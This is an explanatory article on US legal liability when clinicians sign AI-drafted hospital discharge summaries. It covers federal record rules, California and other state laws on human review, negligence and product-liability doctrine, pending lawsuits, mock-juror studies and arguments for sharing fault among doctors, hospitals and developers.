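In American hospitals that take part in Medicare, a federal regulation, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate the entry about it, with a date and time. Orders need their own authentication, so a clinician signs the invented patient's co-amoxiclav prescription separately from her discharge summary. The summary must cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient is going and the provisions for follow-up care. North Dakota Courts' *Federal definitions of designated medical records* lists these requirements and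 the deadline for completing the record, which is 30 days after discharge, although her GP may need the summary within days.

The doctor responsible for the stay normally writes the discharge summary, but can ask a covering doctor or another qualified professional, such as a nurse practitioner, to do it. The rules don't provide for delegating it to software, so whoever signs a language model's draft is responsible for it as if they had written it. An inspector can check that the entry is complete and has a name, date and time, but can't tell from the signature how closely the signer read the draft.

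### "Read and reviewed"

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" are exempt (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The invented patient's instructions need the notice if they go straight to her phone, but not if a nurse has read and reviewed them first.

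The law doesn't define "read and reviewed". The natural meaning is that someone read the text the patient receives. A doctor who scrolls to the end and signs would not qualify for the exception, and neither would a nurse who approved only the English text when the patient receives a Somali translation. "Reviewed" presumably adds something to "read", but it could mean anything from checking that the text makes sense to comparing it with the signed plan. A nurse who read all eight lines of the faulty draft without opening the plan could plausibly claim the exception, even though she could not have known that nobody had booked the scan for 12 March.

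Carolyn Metnick, a partner at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, mentions concerns that the exception could give patients a false sense of security, and advises hospitals to ensure that review doesn't become a rubber stamp. Enforcement may not help much. The law firm Duane Morris (2024) notes that AB 3030 sets no specific penalties and leaves violations to the usual disciplinary bodies, which for most physicians means the Medical Board of California. The board would have to establish whether someone had read a particular message, and the signature may be the hospital's only evidence. A hospital that doubts its reviews can include the notice anyway.

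### Other laws on human review

Other states require human review or reserve clinical work for people, though most of the recent laws concern mental health care. The table draws on Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) and the news site PYMNTS.

| State | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
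|---|---|---|
| Texas | Doctors must personally review all AI-generated patient records | In force |
| Illinois | A licensed provider must sign off any therapy plan that AI recommends | In force since August 2025 |
| Maine, Colorado | Therapists must review AI-generated treatment plans, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently | In force since July and August 2026 |
| Vermont | A mental health professional must review and approve services that use AI | In force since June 2026 |
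| Delaware | No AI can be licensed as a doctor or nurse | Enacted April 2026 |

The Texas requirement is the most relevant to discharge because it covers patient records in general. A separate Texas rule sets a stricter standard of review for behaviour analysts, who must verify that AI-derived information is accurate and record the verification in the client's file. A similar rule for discharge would require much the same record of checking that a careful hospital would keep anyway.

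California has gone further with AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and should take effect in January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars hospitals from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Hospitals must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a clinician whose care is informed by AI decision support "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". AB 1979 exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement.

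The exemption for documentation may not cover discharge summaries, because choosing which findings to report to the GP takes judgement. The word "independently" is just as uncertain. A hospital would argue that a system isn't acting independently if a doctor signs its output, while a patient's lawyer could reply that a doctor who signs without reading hasn't reviewed anything. In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California presented the law as empowering doctors "to make the final call". Under the text, doctors must be able to make that call, but no proof is required that they made it.

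Utah applies a stricter test to insurers from January 2027. According to Silverboard and colleagues, a professional who denies care must use independent medical judgement, not dictated by an AI recommendation. An insurer covered by this law would struggle to comply if it disciplined staff for departing from predicted lengths of stay, as naviHealth allegedly did.

Some proposals would remove the human signer. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared the product. By May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would create a new class of licensed provider for autonomous clinical AI. Idaho and Iowa considered similar bills in 2026, but both legislatures adjourned without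 passing them.

### How negligence law would apply

A patient harmed by a signed draft would usually sue under state negligence law. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

The clinician must take the care that a reasonable clinician would take in the same position. The Medical Board of California (2026) similarly judges a physician's use of AI by the standard of care under the facts and circumstances. Saying that the software wrote it is therefore not a defence in itself. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as buying an assistant without testing it or leaving staff no time to check drafts. Many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence.

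The developer must take reasonable care in design and warnings. It may also face product liability, where the patient must prove a defect but not carelessness.

Suppose the draft lists ibuprofen directly below apixaban, the doctor signs it, and the patient takes both and has a serious stomach bleed. Any doctor should recognise that combination as dangerous without opening the record, so the doctor probably breached the duty of care, and if the hospital employs the doctor, it is liable too. The defence could argue that the patient had ibuprofen at home and would have taken it anyway, but with correct instructions she would have been told to stop. The developer may share the blame if the software failed to use the ward's note, although the developer would point out that the hospital's own medication list was out of date.

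Suppose the draft leaves out the lung nodule, which only the full record would reveal, and the nodule turns out two years later to be cancer. Whether the doctor was negligent depends on which parts of the record a reasonable doctor would have opened. If the doctor ordered the scan, not reading the report is hard to excuse. If the emergency team ordered it on the first night and nobody mentioned it again, expert witnesses could reasonably disagree. Courts give a lot of weight to what doctors customarily do, so if most doctors come to sign drafts after half a minute, that habit could lower the standard of care.

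The case against the hospital is stronger here, especially if it knew that the assistant read progress notes but not radiology reports. The developer may also be liable if it failed to disclose that limit. The patient must still prove causation, which may be the hardest part. Many courts require her to show that an earlier scan would probably have made a difference, though some allow claims for a lost chance of recovery.

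### Whether the developer can point to the signature

A developer's best defence may be that the clinician's failure to correct the draft was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the injury. This argument seems weak for an ordinary oversight, because a developer should expect busy clinicians to miss errors, and foreseeable lapses don't usually break the link.

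California's AB 2575 would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision support system from avoiding liability by blaming the clinician who used it, according to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that his veto message objected to a different part, which would have had the state's Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards in disputes over retaliation against staff. The message didn't mention the liability clause. Existing California law already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but a developer can still try to blame the doctor.

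Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and not to software, but the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes a recent shift. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but dismissed claims based on what the chatbot expressed. If other courts follow this distinction, a patient might find it easier to sue a developer over the nodule than over the ibuprofen, because software that never retrieves radiology reports has an identifiable design flaw, whereas a wrong line in a medicines list is closer to expression.

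### Pending cases and professional bodies

As of August 2026, the health AI lawsuits that the Congressional Research Service examined were mostly at an early stage, and none had produced a finding on the merits. None concerned a signed discharge draft. The closest is a suit against a private health insurer whose algorithm allegedly let physicians deny claims in batches without meaningful review. Formally, a physician made each denial, so the case could test how much legal weight a sign-off carries without such review. The court has ruled that federal benefits law does not displace the plaintiffs' state consumer-protection claims.

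*Winters v. OpenAI*, now grouped with other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, was brought against the developer, not a clinician, and includes a claim based on the unlicensed practice of medicine. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in *AI in Health Care* that the same theories could be used against healthcare providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments.

Professional bodies disagree about where responsibility should lie. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Medical Association wants liability to fall on whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm, which will often be the developer. The two positions are compatible in the ibuprofen case, but in the nodule case they may lead to different defendants.

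In California, a coalition that included physicians and hospitals opposed AB 2575. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, the coalition argued that professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility" and that the bill would create liability and safety problems. National Nurses United, a union that backed AB 1979 and a companion bill, argued that nurses catch errors every day and that companies want machines to overrule them.

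### How mock jurors assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people blame a doctor only slightly less for a mistake if an AI made it too. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of the jurors held the miss against the radiologist. Participants blamed the radiologist less if they were told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* When the AI had missed the abnormality too, this gave the radiologist little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

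That last situation most resembles a doctor who signs a draft that omits the nodule. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were more favourable to a physician who accepted an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, particularly when the advice was standard care, even if it harmed the patient. This result seems to favour the doctor who signs, but the physician in the experiment had considered a recommendation and followed it, which a doctor who never learned of the nodule can't claim to have done.

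How the doctor worked also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The injury was the same in both versions, so participants were apparently responding to the radiologist's effort.

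At discharge, the equivalent would be for the clinician to search the patient's record before opening the model's draft. But a hospital could adopt this procedure for its effect on juries without giving clinicians enough time to do it properly. The participants also read short scenarios alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other.

### Whether the signer should answer for the draft

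The best reason to hold clinicians answerable for what they sign is that it gives them a motive to read the draft. A doctor who could blame the software for every mistake would have less reason to open the patient's record on a busy afternoon. Holding the signer answerable also lets the patient know whom to ask for an explanation.

But blame can improve review only where the reviewer had a real chance of catching the error. Clinicians in the paediatric trial were answerable for what they signed and still missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. The threat of a lawsuit might make a doctor read the invented patient's draft more slowly, but that won't reveal a nodule the draft omits. The hospital and the developer, rather than the doctor, probably chose the software, decided which documents it retrieves and set the number of patients to discharge. They can prevent the same omission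 in thousands of drafts.

If a signature settled who was liable, developers would have little financial reason to reduce the errors that reviewers miss. They could sell a product that writes fluently, state in the contract that a clinician must check everything, and leave the cost of failures to doctors, hospitals and their insurers. Missouri's SB 1598, which did not pass, would have increased the pressure on clinicians by extending malpractice law to negligent or excessive reliance on AI.

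If developers had to pay for every error that clinicians missed at sign-off, they would in effect be insuring doctors who sign without reading. Some would raise prices or withdraw useful functions, such as allergy flags, to avoid the risk. Few proposals would make developers liable for every such error. AB 2575 would have removed one defence without excusing negligent clinicians. A draft federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, described in Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), would make developers and the organisations that deploy AI share liability for reasonably foreseeable harm. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), as introduced, would let patients sue the developer for a defective design, or in some circumstances the deployer instead.

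Shared liability fits the evidence on how doctors review drafts better than holding the doctor liable for everything or for nothing. The doctor should bear much of the blame for signing a summary that lists ibuprofen beside apixaban, while the hospital and developer should bear most of it when the summary omits a nodule that the software never retrieved. Many states already let juries divide fault among defendants. To do that fairly, juries would need to know what the doctor could see at the time, so the hospital would have to keep the unedited draft and a list of the documents used to write it, as well as the signed summary.
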